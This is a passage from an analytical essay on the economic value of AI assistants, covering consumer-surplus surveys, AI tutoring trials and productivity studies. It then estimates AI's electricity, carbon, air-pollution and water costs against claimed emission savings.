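People use general-purpose assistants for much more than translation, but some critics say these products do only harm. Their case is stronger than it sounds. Joshi found no assistant that had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions. Researchers find productivity gains in particular tasks, but the gains are hard to see in national statistics. Much of the use also looks trivial. In July 2025, half of American users would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $3, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026).

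The same survey is also some of the best evidence against the critics, because "purely costly" means that the benefit is zero.

### Putting a value on a free product

Most people pay nothing for an assistant, so its price is a poor guide to its worth. Economists instead use consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone would demand at least $30 to go without a free assistant for a month, their surplus is $30 a month. That figure already accounts for alternatives, because they could still use a search engine or ask a friend.

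The best-known estimate comes from a newspaper article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They estimate that generative AI produced $97 billion of consumer surplus in the United States in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google made about $7 billion in American revenue from it that year.

The method is a survey of people who already use the tools. Each person sees one sum of money, picked at random, and says whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange. The share who refuse falls as the offer rises. In the figures that Collis has presented, 55.9% refused $1, 42.1% refused $20 and 12.2% refused $400. The average value per user is the area under this curve:

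$$
\text{average value} = \int_0^{400} S(p)\,dp
$$

where $S(p)$ is the share who refuse an offer of $p$ dollars. Joining the seven published points with straight lines gives $98 a month, which is the figure Collis used. Multiplying it by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives the $97 billion.

Most of the $98 comes from people who turned down large offers:

| Range of offers | Share refusing, from the bottom of the range to the top | Contribution to the average |
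|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 100% to 42.1% | $9.5 |
| $20 to $55 | 42.1% to 28.4% | $12.3 |
| $55 to $150 | 28.4% to 27.5% | $26.6 |
| $150 to $400 | 27.5% to 12.2% | $49.6 |

The third row is suspicious because almost tripling the offer barely changed the share who refused. This suggests some people weren't paying much attention to the amount. If the 12.2% who refused $400 did so on principle and actually valued the tools at nothing, the average would fall to $49 and the total to about $49 billion.

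Later surveys give higher totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate $116 billion a year for July 2025 and $172 billion for March 2026, when 115 million users valued generative AI at an average of $124.50 a month. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came entirely from more users, as the value per user fell slightly. The median value per user is far lower than the average and less stable. It was $11.48 in March 2026, and for July 2025 the paper gives $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

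Several things could inflate these totals. Nobody had to give anything up, and people often overstate values when no money changes hands. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they may be keener on AI than other users. Almost half used AI for their jobs, so some may have given higher values because they feared falling behind at work.

Other features lower the estimate. The researchers cap the value per person at $500 a month, although 12% refused that offer in March 2026. People might also value a year of access at more than twelve times a month of access, because they can postpone things if they lose the tools for only a month.

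Consumer surplus also differs from net benefit because it leaves out investors' losses. If a company spends $25 a month serving someone who pays nothing and values the service at $30, the survey records $30, but society gains only $5.

Even so, the surplus is unlikely to be zero. At least half of users valued access at $11.48 a month or more in March 2026. If that half valued it at exactly $11.48 and everyone else at nothing, the total would be about $8 billion a year. That is the lowest total consistent with the median, if people answered truthfully.

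### Products that people wish did not exist

The surveys ask each person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. That is the right question for a product like coffee, but it can give badly misleading results for a product that hurts people who don't use it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this on social media with college students and real payments. Students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, and $47 for Instagram. But on average they would have paid $28 to have all students, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The usual survey would have recorded a $59 benefit from TikTok, even though the average user would have paid to get rid of it. The published version (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion and calls such cases product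 market traps.

An assistant could be a trap in the same way. Suppose a hundred students take a course graded on a curve, and each would want $40 to give up their assistant while the others kept theirs, because their rank would drop. The survey would add up these amounts and record a benefit of $4,000. If the assistant changes nothing except rank, its real benefit is zero, because the curve gives out the same number of each grade either way. If the students also learn less, the benefit is negative. Job applicants who all polish their letters with ChatGPT are in much the same position.

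This can't be true of every use, since someone who asks how to descale a kettle gains just as much if the neighbours have an assistant too. In the March 2026 survey, 83% of users sought information, 55% practical guidance and 54% help with writing. People who used AI for information, guidance or technical problems valued it more than similar people who didn't. For writing, where competition with other people seems most likely, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. This is some evidence that rivalry doesn't explain most of the surplus, though people who used AI at work also valued it more, and some of that value may come from keeping up with colleagues. The direct test would be to ask people, as in the social media experiment, how much they would accept, or pay, for their whole class or office to go without assistants.

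### Tutors that helped, did little or did harm

An assistant can also change what people are able to do without it, and users can't easily judge this. Trials of AI tutors measure it with tests, and three trials reported in 2026 had conflicting results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone that randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classrooms to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the aims and wrote the opening prompts, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained far more. The results imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for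 one who started the same distance below. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing who had used Gemini.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Struggling students practised mathematics on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with access to its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy seems to produce similar gains without the tutor, perhaps because students made little use of it. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

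Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI study assistant to their courses or not (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities by 0.90. Across all the courses, access lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weaker.

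The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had only one session. If all the harm fell on the users, their grades would have dropped by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15). That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, often after one session.

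So most of the fall must have come from something else. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could produce a large difference by chance. Students may also have taken the new assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework. In that case the harm would be real, but nobody could learn how to avoid it from a trial of the university's own tool. The trial was still worth running. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost asked for it before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

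A fourth trial helps to explain the contrast. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools, such as coaches that ask questions or simulated clients to interview. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The instructors were volunteers, and they knew which of their classes had the tools. The researchers also excluded ten classes because students could have used AI in the exams, which was sensible but not planned in advance.

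| Trial | Who decided when to use the AI | Use | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | The teacher, during lessons | 69% of students reached 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | The student, during set practice | Messages in 17% of sessions with a mistake | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Maryland | The student, at any time | 15% ever used it | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Varied, in a design by the instructor | Uneven | +0.26 to +0.32 |

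The gains came where a teacher had built the AI into the course, and most students who had to seek it out didn't. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that, among younger children learning to read, nearly half of those left to use an AI tutor by themselves never did, even with time set aside for it.

The tool's design matters too. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students instead of answering for them avoided this harm. In Sierra Leone, Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students rather than give them answers.

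The alternative also differs between countries. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, so extra explanation is very valuable there, while most American undergraduates can already open a free chatbot on their phones. Comparisons with human tutors can also make the AI look better than it is. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school, gave equivalent gains. But it counted gains as equivalent if they were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, a margin almost as large as the whole effect found in Sierra Leone.

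Teachers can rely on AI as well. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a randomised trial that gave teachers an AI assistant for planning lessons and writing materials. Their students felt less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers did worse in final exams.

### Faster tasks and small totals

Workplace results vary in a similar way. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an LLM that suggested replies. Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour, and novices gained the most. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet.

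*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments on millions of users and products at an online retailer that added generative AI to seven parts of its business, including customer service and advertising. The increase in sales ranged from zero to about 16%. As with eBay's translations, the benefit to society is smaller than the rise in sales.

Some careful studies found no gain or a loss. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks that 16 experienced developers were doing on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. The developers' mistaken estimates are still a reason for caution about reports of time saved, many of which rely on asking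 people.

Also in 2025, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but their earnings and hours had not changed detectably, and the data ruled out average effects above 1%. This doesn't rule out productivity gains, because a worker who saves an hour a week may spend it on better work or a longer break, and neither shows up in pay.

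Large gains in a task can be hard to see in national productivity figures if AI supports only a small share of work hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI supports between 1% and 7% of work hours. If each of those hours became 15% more productive, as in customer support, total output per hour would rise by between 0.15% and 1.05%. Ordinary year-to-year variation can easily hide a change that small.

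The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) notes that research on the whole economy still relies mostly on models rather than measured output. One such model, in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), projects that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035 because of AI, or about 0.15% a year. The paper warns that there was little data on AI's early effects, and since capabilities have grown quickly, the projection could easily be too low.

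Optimists point to American productivity. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet that Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. The bet is a good test of whether growth has picked up, but a poor way to measure how much AI contributed, because the period began almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

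### Proofs in mathematics and software

Some benefits of LLMs can't be measured by surveying users or counting sales. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write and improve programs, found a way to multiply certain four-by-four grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. People chose the problem and wrote the test that scored each attempt, and anyone can check the answer by working it through. LLMs have since proved much harder results, including famous open conjectures. A program can check every step of such a proof, so readers don't have to trust the model.

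Hardly anyone pays for a theorem, and its uses may take decades to appear. Without AI, somebody would usually have proved it later, so the benefit is the years gained, as with a drug that AI helps develop sooner. If a mathematician supplied the central idea and the model worked out the details, the model deserves credit only for the time it saved.

The value of proofs about software is easier to estimate in dollars. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that a program can never fail in some stated way, for example by reading memory it shouldn't. This can take experts years by hand, so most software isn't formally verified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a widely used program has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and the program will be used for five years. Proving the flaw absent is worth about $5 million. If the proof costs $8 million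 by hand, nobody will pay for it. If an LLM and a few weeks of expert review bring the cost down to $200,000, society gains about $4.8 million that it wouldn't have gained without the LLM.

People still have to decide what to prove. A proof that a tax program never crashes doesn't show that it calculates the right tax.

### Whether the benefits are worth the cost

Assistants can be useful and still fail a cost-benefit test. The American surplus could be anywhere from about $8 billion to more than $183 billion a year, and it overlaps to an unknown extent with the value of better teaching, faster work and new proofs. A critic who accepts these figures can argue that the electricity use, pollution, fraud and psychological harm outweigh the benefits. Relatively small harms would be enough at the bottom of the range, but at the top they would have to exceed about $1,500 a year for each American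 user.

The other argument that still holds is that people could get most of the benefit for less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and no detectable gain from using several products. If one of the assistants disappeared, its users would probably lose little by switching to another. Value per user also fell slightly between March and July 2026, which weakens the case for building more data centres to get better chatbots, though the fall may only mean that the newest users were casual ones.

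Cheaper alternatives aren't always available, however. An older or smaller model can explain how to descale a kettle, but it may not be able to prove a theorem or verify a program. The case for the most expensive models therefore depends on the hardest tasks, which the surveys of ordinary users hardly measure.

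## Count electricity, pollution and carbon, and assign them to the right use

Much of the harm from AI's electricity use falls on people other than the user, such as those who live downwind of a power station or haven't been born yet. Surveys of people who use assistants can't measure this harm. To assign it to a use of AI, an analyst needs to know how much electricity the use takes, how much damage each unit of electricity does, and how much energy AI saves elsewhere.

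### How much electricity AI uses

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, enough to power about 370,000 British homes for a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) estimates that the world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centres accounted for about 1.7%.

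Even this total is disputed. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (IANS, 2026) gives 447 TWh for 2025 and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026. The IEA first projected 950 TWh for 2030, but its November outlook expects about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

These totals include e-mail, banking and video streaming. The IEA says that data centres built for AI will triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, and Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, adds that use in conventional ones will grow by 40%. If $A$ is the amount that the AI centres used in 2025, then

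$$
3A + 1.4\,(485 - A) = 950
$$

which gives about 169 TWh, or 35% of the total.

de Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, relies on estimates based on how many AI chips the industry can make. They put the power demand of AI systems at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and up to 23 gigawatts a year later. Over a full year, those would come to 82 and 201 TWh. The upper figure is too high for 2025 as a whole, because the machines arrived during the year. A level halfway between the two gives 142 TWh, fairly close to the 169 TWh from the IEA's growth rates.

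Nobody can check either number against company accounts. De Vries-Gao looked at eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and found that none reports how much electricity its AI uses. Definitions of AI use also vary. The IEA estimated that AI systems used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Data centres designed for AI used 169 TWh in 2025, up 50% in a year, which implies about 113 TWh in 2024, or 27% of the data-centre total. Part of the gap probably arises because these buildings also run other software. "AI" also covers systems that choose advertisements and rank videos, which companies ran long before ChatGPT, and no estimate separates their electricity use from that of assistants.

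AI used an estimated 80 to 200 TWh in 2025, less than 1% of the world's electricity. The calculations below use 169 TWh.

### Two true figures that mislead

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television. They all work for Google, but their measurement is the most detailed that any large provider has published. A billion such prompts a day would use 88 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.05% of the 169 terawatt-hours.

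Quoting Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt makes AI's electricity use look negligible. Dividing the 169 TWh by a year of prompts, at a billion a day, errs in the other direction, giving 463 watt-hours per prompt, nearly 2,000 times Google's figure. That would attribute to someone asking for a recipe the electricity used for other people's videos, other companies' software agents and the training of every model.

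Google's figure covers more than critics often assume, including the AI chips, the computers that house them, cooling, and idle machines kept ready for surges in demand. A narrower method that counts mainly the busy chips gives 0.10 watt-hours. Such choices explain much of the disagreement between published estimates. Two measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1, differ by a factor of six.

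The figure leaves out training, data storage, networks outside Google, the user's device and the construction of the data centre. Training adds less per prompt than people might expect. Suppose training a model takes 50 gigawatt-hours, an invented but plausible amount, and the model then answers a billion prompts a day for a year. Training would add 0.14 watt-hours to each prompt. Even if failed runs and experiments used ten times as much energy as the training itself, the total would stay under 2 watt-hours per prompt.

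Using the median causes a larger omission. The median is the energy used by the middle prompt when all prompts are ranked by energy use. The IEA says that reasoning, video generation and tasks that agents carry out in many steps on their own can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. Suppose that 1% of a billion daily prompts each used 1,000 times the usual amount. The median would still be 0.24 watt-hours, but the average would be 2.64, and the year's total would rise from 88 to 963 gigawatt-hours.

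Old figures are also misleading because AI's energy use per task is falling quickly. A widely quoted 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT prompt at about 3 watt-hours, and Elsworth and colleagues report that Gemini's energy per prompt fell 33-fold in one year. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI centres still rose by 50% in 2025. The centres therefore did at least fifteen times as much work as the year before.

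Some of that growth is a rebound effect, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. Few people would run an agent all night if each step cost what it did in 2023. The growth also has other causes, such as better models and heavy investment, so efficiency doesn't explain all of it.

### Marginal and average energy

How much electricity one more prompt adds depends on when someone sends it. At a quiet hour, it may only make an idle machine busy, and it probably adds less than Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours, because that figure includes a share of the electricity idle machines use. At the busiest hour, a lasting increase in prompts makes the company install more machines, so each prompt should be assigned a share of them.

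A person choosing between an assistant and a search engine can use 0.24 watt-hours as a reasonable, slightly high estimate of the electricity a short question to the assistant uses. A school that gives an assistant to thousands of pupils should add a share of the electricity used by spare machines and by training any new model the company builds because of such customers. A council judging a new data centre should count all the electricity the centre would use.

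The same distinction applies to power stations. De Vries-Gao estimates from the IEA's totals that generating electricity for data centres in 2024 emitted an average of 396 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. But the emissions a new data centre adds depend on which plants raise their output to supply it. If those with spare capacity are gas plants, the added electricity comes from gas, even in a region with many wind farms.

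Contracts for clean power make emissions harder to count. Google's estimate of emissions per prompt gives credit for the renewable electricity the company buys. If a contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the company deserves the credit. If it buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers lose that power and may get electricity from gas instead. Kauf reports that technology companies do both. This is the deadweight problem again, because the credit depends on whether the plant would have run without the contract.

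### From carbon to money

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does, now and in the future. Economists estimate it by modelling the extra warming from a tonne, the lost crops, deaths and flooded property that result, and the present value of those losses. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate was $190 a tonne at a discount rate of 2%. The estimate was $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%, which shows that much of the uncertainty comes from how much weight future damage gets.

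Multiplying the steps together gives the harm:

$$
\text{carbon damage} = \text{electricity} \times \text{emissions per unit} \times \text{social cost per tonne}
$$

Generating 169 TWh emits about 67 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and causes $12.7 billion in climate damage. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI emitted between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes in 2025, and the middle of that range is close to New York City's yearly emissions. Applying the lowest and highest social costs above to that range gives damage of about $4 billion to $27 billion a year. A billion short text prompts a day account for only $6.6 million a year.

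These numbers leave out emissions from making the chips and buildings, which are usually smaller than those from running them. Future emissions depend heavily on where companies build data centres. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States in 2030, coal to supply nearly half in China, and renewables to supply about 70% in the European Union.

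### From smoke to deaths

Power stations that burn coal or gas, and the diesel generators that data centres keep for emergencies, also emit fine particles and gases that form more of them in the air. The particles enter the lungs and blood and raise the risk of heart disease, stroke and lung cancer. *Health-Informed Computing* (2024), which Han and colleagues first published as *The Unpaid Toll*, is the best-known attempt to estimate this harm for data centres.

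The researchers first estimate how much electricity data centres use in each region, and how much pollution the power plants there and the on-site generators emit. They then use COBRA, an Environmental Protection Agency model, to estimate how the wind spreads that pollution from county to county. Using formulas from long-term health studies, they estimate how many illnesses and deaths the extra pollution causes, and they convert those into money with standard values such as the value of a statistical life.

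The third step usually takes this form, where $P$ is the number of people, $y_0$ their normal yearly death rate, $\Delta C$ the increase in fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre, and $\beta$ the strength of the effect:

$$
\text{extra deaths} = P \times y_0 \times \left(1 - e^{-\beta\,\Delta C}\right)
$$

Suppose gas turbines raise particle levels by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre, too little for residents to notice, in an area of a million people where 8,000 normally die each year. A common estimate is that death rates rise by 6% for every extra 10 micrograms, which makes $\beta$ about 0.0058. The turbines would then cause 4.7 extra deaths a year, worth $66 million at the American value of $14.2 million per death.

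Han and colleagues projected that American data centres could cause about 1,300 early deaths and more than $20 billion in health costs in 2030. Valued at $14.2 million each, the deaths account for $18.5 billion of that, so the total depends mostly on the estimated number of deaths. That estimate rests on a forecast of electricity demand and on the assumption that even small increases in particle pollution do proportionate harm. Most health agencies accept that assumption, though the evidence is thinner where the air is already clean. Emissions from backup generators are also uncertain. For Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, Han and colleagues assumed that generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow.

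The estimate covers all data centres, but at the IEA's growth rates, AI centres will use about 53% of data-centre electricity in 2030. Their share of the estimate is therefore roughly 700 deaths and $11 billion, and assistants account for only part of that.

A data centre's location can matter more than how much electricity it uses. Some developers can't wait for a grid connection, so they install their own gas turbines. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects planned in the United States, though the IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Kauf also finds that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) examines one site where the turbines created a pollution hotspot that crossed a state border. A national average would miss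 this harm to local people, almost all of which would be avoided if the same data centre ran on a hydroelectric grid.

For a rough estimate, the two kinds of damage can be combined into a single price per kilowatt-hour. If the United States has 45% of the world's data-centre demand, the same as its share of capacity, its data centres will use about 430 TWh in 2030, and the $20 billion comes to about 4.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Carbon adds 7.5 cents at $190 a tonne. The total hidden cost is about 12 cents, similar to what many American businesses pay for the electricity itself. It could be several times higher beside a coal plant and close to zero on a clean grid.

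### Water and electricity bills

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power stations that supply them. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, or five drops, counts only the cooling. De Vries-Gao estimates that generating electricity for large American data centres takes about 3.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. This adds 0.8 millilitres to a prompt, making the total about four times Google's figure. At that rate, it would still take about 450 prompts to use half a litre.

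De Vries-Gao estimates that AI used 312 to 765 billion litres of water in 2025. The upper end exceeds the IEA's estimate of 560 billion litres for all data centres in 2023 because the IEA assumes much less water per unit of electricity. Global totals matter little here. The water that power plants consume varies more than tenfold between the grids that supply Apple, Google and Meta, and a litre taken from a dry river basin in summer does far more harm than one taken from a wet region.

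The effect on electricity bills also varies by place. A large, steady customer can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity by sharing the fixed cost of power lines, but if there is no spare capacity, everyone may pay for new plants. Kauf compares changes in demand and price across American states and several countries from 2019 to 2024 and finds no necessary link between them. But most of those years came before the current building boom, and the IEA warns that data centres can raise prices when they arrive faster than new supply. Part of any increase is only a transfer from households to the owners of existing power stations, but it still harms families who can't pay their heating bills.

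### Whether AI saves more carbon than it emits

Against these harms, defenders set the emissions that AI could prevent. A good estimate of the saving has to go through several steps:

$$
\text{saving} = \text{emissions affected} \times \text{cut where people use AI} \times \text{adoption} \times \text{share due to AI} \times (1 - \text{rebound})
$$

Suppose that buildings with automatic heating and cooling emit 3,000 million tonnes a year, and AI controls can cut that by 10%, a technical potential of 300 million tonnes. If 40% of buildings adopt the controls, the saving falls to 120 million. If ordinary programmable controls would have achieved half of that, 60 million is due to AI. If people then use a fifth of the saving to keep their rooms more comfortable, 48 million remains. Every number here except the 10% is invented, but the example shows how a headline figure can be more than six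 times the final result even when the arithmetic is correct.

#### The IEA's adoption scenario

The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) put this at around 5% of energy-related emissions. For example, AI can find methane leaks in satellite images, choose better routes for vehicles (saving 5% to 10%), run heating and cooling more efficiently (about 10%) and improve the fuel mix in cement kilns (more than 2%).

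The savings for each sector are credible because companies have already achieved them in particular places, but the assumption of wide adoption is weaker. The IEA states that there is "currently no momentum" to ensure that the applications spread, and that their total effect could be marginal without better data, skills and rules. The 1,400 million tonnes is therefore an estimate of what would be saved if many obstacles disappeared, not a forecast.

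The share of the savings due to AI is also uncertain, because companies can find leaks with ordinary infrared cameras and some will improve their routes with older software. Rebound could be large too. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars drawing passengers away from trains and buses.

A newer IEA calculation also includes the energy demand that could come from faster economic growth. Well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. But if AI makes the economy grow faster, the extra activity could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. The percentages may not share the same base, but growth could cancel most or all of the saving. The extra output would still be a benefit, and the climate effect would depend on how clean the energy was.

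The IEA projects that data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, so a quarter of the scenario's 1,400 million tonnes of savings would offset them. If 40% of those savings occurred, half of that was due to AI, and rebound cancelled a fifth of AI's share, 224 million tonnes would remain. That is less than the emissions of all data centres, and perhaps about equal to AI's part of them. Whether AI raises or lowers emissions overall therefore depends on guesses about adoption.

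IEA analysts argued in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, that fears that AI will greatly accelerate climate change appear overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve it.

#### Stern's estimate

The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues made a much larger estimate in 2025, that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three areas. Their work is one of the eight sources that Joshi reviewed. About 1.8 billion tonnes of the cut would come from electricity, through better management of wind and solar power. Another 0.9 to 3.0 billion would come from meat and dairy, as AI helped companies make better substitutes, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from cars, through cheaper electric vehicles and more sharing. They put the emissions from AI's electricity at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

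Stern and colleagues use a path without extra AI as the counterfactual to a faster path with it. The faster path is an assumption, because no country has yet followed it. For example, AI may help a laboratory design a protein that tastes like beef, but the carbon saving also requires factories, permission to sell the protein, a lower price and millions of people who change what they eat. If any of those fails, the benefit shrinks. Some of the change would also happen without AI, since solar panels and batteries were getting cheaper long before machine learning was used to optimise them.

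In their defence, Stern and colleagues describe a potential and explain what it would take to reach it. They argue that market forces alone are unlikely to steer AI towards climate work, and call for governments to do so. They also cover only three areas, leaving out gains elsewhere. Their allowance for AI's emissions is generous, since even the low end exceeds the IEA's newer figure for all data centres. If the IEA's figure is right, 11% of their lowest saving would offset it. The estimate is best read as an argument for public investment in particular tools, and not as a reason to credit a company in advance for building data centres for chatbots.

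#### Google's 5% to 10%

Google has repeated a claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Joshi traced the claim to a report that Google had commissioned from Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. That report cited the consultancy's own 2021 blog post, which attributed the range to the firm's experience with clients.

A consultancy may well know what its clients saved, but those clients had chosen to pay for advice on cutting emissions, and many probably had easy savings to make. Extending their results to the world assumes that every company, farm and household adopts the same measures with equal success. The calculation also does not separate the effect of AI from that of the consultants, or allow for rebound. Analysts should not use the range until someone publishes the underlying data.

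#### Google's solar tool

Google also compared the 6 million tonnes saved by solar installations with the 1,000 tonnes from a year of running its mapping tool, wrongly crediting the tool with everything the panels save. The tool would still offset its 1,000 tonnes if it caused one in every 6,000 of the installations, assuming they all save equal amounts, and it very likely does so by helping homeowners see which roofs get enough sun. An honest claim would have given the number of extra installations the tool caused, perhaps estimated by comparing towns that got it early with towns that got it late, and the result might still have been impressive.

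Most of the savings in all these estimates come from specialised systems, as Joshi's coding suggests, so assistants can't claim them as an offset.

### Charging two uses with their own energy

Each use of AI should be assigned the electricity it consumes. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* offers scientists a free calculator that estimates the footprint of a single project, including hardware, cooling, water and the local grid. A rough estimate can be worked out in a few lines.

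California's wildfire cameras are a narrow use of AI. The 1,240 cameras each take 12 photos every two minutes, or 10.7 million a day in total. If a 300-watt chip checks 20 images a second, the whole network needs about 1.9 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater, and uses 16,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At 12 cents of harm per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about $2,000 a year. Even if the chip were a hundred times slower, the harm would be under 1% of the cameras' $31 million cost. Objections to the cameras would have to rest on something else, such as false alarms or price.

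Assigning harm to an assistant is harder, because the amount depends on what people do with it and on how much of the system's harm should count against their use. The table uses the same 12 cents, Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a text prompt, and 1,000 times that energy for a demanding agent task.

| Use | Electricity in a year | Harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detection for 1,240 cameras | 16,000 kWh | $2,000 |
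| One person, ten text prompts a day | 0.9 kWh | 11 cents |
| One person, ten demanding agent tasks a day | 876 kWh | $105 |
| A billion text prompts a day | 88 GWh | $10.5 million |
| All data centres built for AI, 2025 | 169 TWh | $20 billion |

Someone who asks a few questions a day does almost no environmental harm, and has more reason to feel guilty about a single car journey. Someone who runs agents all day does about 1,000 times as much, enough that a cleaner grid or a smaller model makes a real difference.

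Charging assistants with the average cost instead gives an upper limit. If 45% of the $20 billion arose in the United States and were divided among the country's 115 million users of generative AI, each user's share would be about $80 a year. That is certainly too much for assistants alone, because it includes advertising systems, companies' own software and models for other countries' users. But it is the relevant limit for anyone who argues that the data centres exist mainly for chatbots. It will rise if electricity use grows faster than the number of users, which is likely as agents spread.

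## Estimate harms spread over many people

Long-term health studies let researchers estimate how many people power-station smoke kills, but nobody has made comparable measurements of most other harms that AI spreads over many people. These include fraud, faked sexual images, loneliness, lost entry-level jobs and a web filling up with machine-written junk.

Each person's loss tends to be small and to have several possible causes. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may be lonely because of it, or may have started because they were lonely. Almost anyone can use a chatbot, so researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. Many victims also can't tell whether AI was involved. A pensioner who loses money to a fake investment club may never learn that software wrote the messages, and a graduate who gets no interviews can't tell whether AI or a rise in interest rates eliminated the job.

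Despite these difficulties, critics of AI still need to ask what would have happened without it, just as its defenders do. Blaming AI for all the money criminals steal with its help repeats Google's mistake of crediting its mapping tool with everything the solar panels saved.

### What incident databases record

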